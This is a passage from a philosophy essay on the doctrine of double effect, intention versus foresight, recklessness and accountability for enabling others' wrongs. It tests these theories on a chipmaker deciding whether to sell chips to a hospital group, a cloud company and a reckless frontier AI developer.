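Moschella gives a different reason for treating intended harm more strictly. She works within the natural law tradition, which holds that people must never intentionally damage basic human goods such as life and health. The ends and means people choose shape their character in a way that accepted side effects don't. A ban on every foreseen harm would also be impossible to obey, since selling a chip and refusing to sell it can both have bad side effects. A seller can always avoid aiming at those effects, however.

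This explains why an absolute prohibition would have to concern intention. It won't persuade readers who reject absolute prohibitions, and Moschella says her defense depends on the wider theory.

Moschella also tests the doctrine on someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards a politician whose policies he dislikes. In one version he wants only to save the five, and in the other he also wants the politician dead. She asks what he could honestly tell the politician's widower in each version. Similarly, after a disaster, only the first two owners could truthfully tell the bereaved that they hadn't been counting on anyone's death. That would matter a great deal to the families. But Thomson could agree, and say that the difference shows what kind of man the third owner is.

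### The chairman who didn't care

Joshua Knobe found that people are more willing to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, which raises a separate problem for the doctrine. In his 2003 experiment, he gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story that could almost be about an indifferent chipmaker.

In both versions, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new program will increase profits. The program will also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environmental effect and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the predicted side effect follows. Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said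 he had helped it intentionally.

Knobe found a similar gap with a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order moved them into the line of fire, 77% of respondents said he had put them there intentionally, compared with 30% who said he had intentionally moved them out of it when the order did that instead. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a large replication project, gave the chairman's story to almost 8,000 people and found an even larger gap than Knobe had. Gilbert Harman had already noticed the pattern in 1976, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

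The chairman's knowledge and indifference are the same in both versions, which differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad. People's moral judgment therefore seems to influence what they call intentional. If people call a harm intended because they already condemn the act, calling it intended can't explain why the act is wrong.

Defenders of the doctrine can answer that Knobe asked whether the chairman acted intentionally, which is not quite the same as asking what he intended. Scanlon, a critic of the doctrine, also draws this distinction. People do something intentionally in a wide sense if they know they are doing it, but their intention in the narrow sense is their reason for doing it. The doctrine uses the narrow sense, and in both stories the chairman's reason is profit. When later researchers asked whether it was the chairman's intention to harm the environment, far fewer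 people said yes.

Richard Holton suggested in 2010 that people might treat the two versions differently because someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, even if he gives it no thought, while someone who follows a norm does so intentionally only if he lets it guide him. The chairman who happens to help the environment isn't guided by the norm. If Holton is right, people's answers reflect a real difference between the cases and not just their disapproval.

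In another experiment, from 2008, Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian described a city planner who feels terrible that cleaning up pollution will increase joblessness but goes ahead. Most people said that he didn't increase joblessness intentionally. Many people would therefore probably say that the indifferent chipmaker endangers the public intentionally and that the sorry one doesn't, even though both have the same plan. A defender of the doctrine has to reject that distinction and judge both by the plan.

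### Condemning the seller for recklessness

Critics of the doctrine can still fault the indifferent chipmaker by arguing that a seller is reckless if it knowingly takes an unjustified risk, whatever it intends. Criminal law commonly uses recklessness as a standard, and usually treats it as less serious than acting with knowledge or purpose.

Roughley argues that people's responsibility for a harm depends on how much control they had over it. Control depends partly on what they knew, so responsibility rises with how likely they thought the harm was. He thinks intention seems important mainly because people usually aim at things they expect to achieve. He sees no difference in responsibility between an intended harm and a foreseen one that the agent thought equally likely.

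He illustrates the point with an English case from 1974. Mrs Hyam poured petrol through a rival's letter box and lit it, meaning only to frighten her, but the fire killed the woman's daughters. The judges disagreed about how to define intention, but they agreed that knowingly taking a serious enough risk of death could be sufficient for murder.

On this account, the indifferent owner and the regretful one are equally reckless if the risk was unjustified and they thought harm equally likely. An owner who sincerely believed there was no risk wouldn't be reckless, even if he believed it only because it suited him. Critics would have to call him negligent instead, arguing that he should have known better.

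Responsibility is harder to judge by probability when the possible harm is unlikely but catastrophic. If responsibility rises with the likelihood of harm, a seller who adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing billions of people seems to bear very little. Yet the size of the possible loss can still make the risk unjustified. Judging sellers by probability therefore requires a judgment about proportionality as much as double effect does.

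### Wrongs done through someone else

In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) discusses people whose conduct is wrong only because it risks enabling somebody else's wrongdoing. For example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. Neither intends the damage. The worker is still answerable for the damage because he could have foreseen the theft, he made it significantly more likely, and it wouldn't have happened without him.

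Bazargan-Forward uses "accountable" to mean that others may impose burdens on the enabler to prevent the harm or compensate the victims. If a chipmaker wrongly supplied a dangerous training run, a government could make it bear more of the burden of stopping the run than an uninvolved company.

The enabler often creates less risk than the person who acts next. If a sale raises the chance of a reckless run by 50 percentage points, and the run has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in disaster, the sale adds a one-in-2,000 chance of disaster. But a chipmaker that supplies 20 reckless developers may create more risk than any one of them.

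Bazargan-Forward's main claim is that the person who acts second commits an extra wrong. The vandal wrongs the person whose property is damaged, but also wrongs the worker by using the worker's mistake for an end the worker rejects, which makes the worker liable for the damage. A reckless developer might likewise wrong its supplier. This extra wrong depends on whether the supplier rejects, or is disposed to reject, what the customer does, so the sorry owner has a better claim to this complaint than the indifferent one, though both remain liable to the public.

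Suppliers can also lose the right to complain. Bazargan-Forward imagines a man who gets rid of his gun collection by throwing it from his car in a high-crime area. A criminal who uses one of the guns to commit murder wrongs the man, but the man would be hypocritical to complain. A chipmaker that courted a developer it knew to be reckless would be in much the same position.

This account is hard to apply to chip sales for two reasons. It assumes that the enabler has already acted wrongly, so a chipmaker can't use it to decide whether to make a sale. It also covers only harms that wouldn't have happened without the enabler, and by design excludes cases in which someone else would have done the same. If a rival would have supplied identical chips on the same day, the account doesn't settle what the chipmaker is answerable for.

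### Three customers, four theories

The table compares the theories' verdicts on the chipmaker's three customers, assuming the frontier developer plans a reckless run and the chipmaker knows it.

| Theory | Hospital group | Cloud company | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Permissible | Permissible with a proportionate reason and reasonable precautions | Wrong if the reason is too slight, and wrong whatever the benefits if the chipmaker intends a choice it knows to be unjustified |
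| Scanlon's view | Permissible | Permissible if the reasons for the sale are good enough | Wrong if the reasons are too slight, whatever the chipmaker intends |
| Recklessness | No fault | At fault if it knowingly accepts an unjustified risk of misuse | At fault if it knows that supplying the run is an unjustified risk |
| Bazargan-Forward | Nothing to answer for | Answerable if the sale was wrongly risky and a user's foreseeable wrongdoing needed its chips | Answerable if the sale was wrong and the disaster needed its chips, though other things being equal the developer answers for more |

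The theories give the same verdict on the hospital and largely the same verdict on the cloud company. They also imply that an ordinary sale to the reckless developer is wrong, for much the same reason, which is that nothing justifies the risk. For a chipmaker that wants only revenue, the doctrine's ban on intending harm makes almost no difference to the verdict.

Double effect adds most when someone aims at an unlikely harm. Suppose the owner betting on a crash thinks there is only a one-in-10,000 chance that the model will cause it. If responsibility depended on likelihood alone, he would be no more responsible than an owner who sees the same chance but dreads the crash. That seems wrong, as would treating a sniper who will probably miss like a careless hunter with the same chance of hitting someone. Roughley could condemn the owner's attitude, but Wedgwood's version of double effect condemns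 his action.

The doctrine also adds something when a seller shares a customer's bad aim but is easy to replace. For example, a chipmaker's engineers might help design a pathogen because they want it to work, though ten other firms would have helped just as well. The chipmaker may have added no risk, and Bazargan-Forward's account doesn't cover the case because the harm would have happened anyway. Scanlon could still say that nothing justifies helping with mass murder. Double effect gives a more specific reason, which is that the engineers have made the buyer's success part of their own plan, whether or not other firms would have helped.
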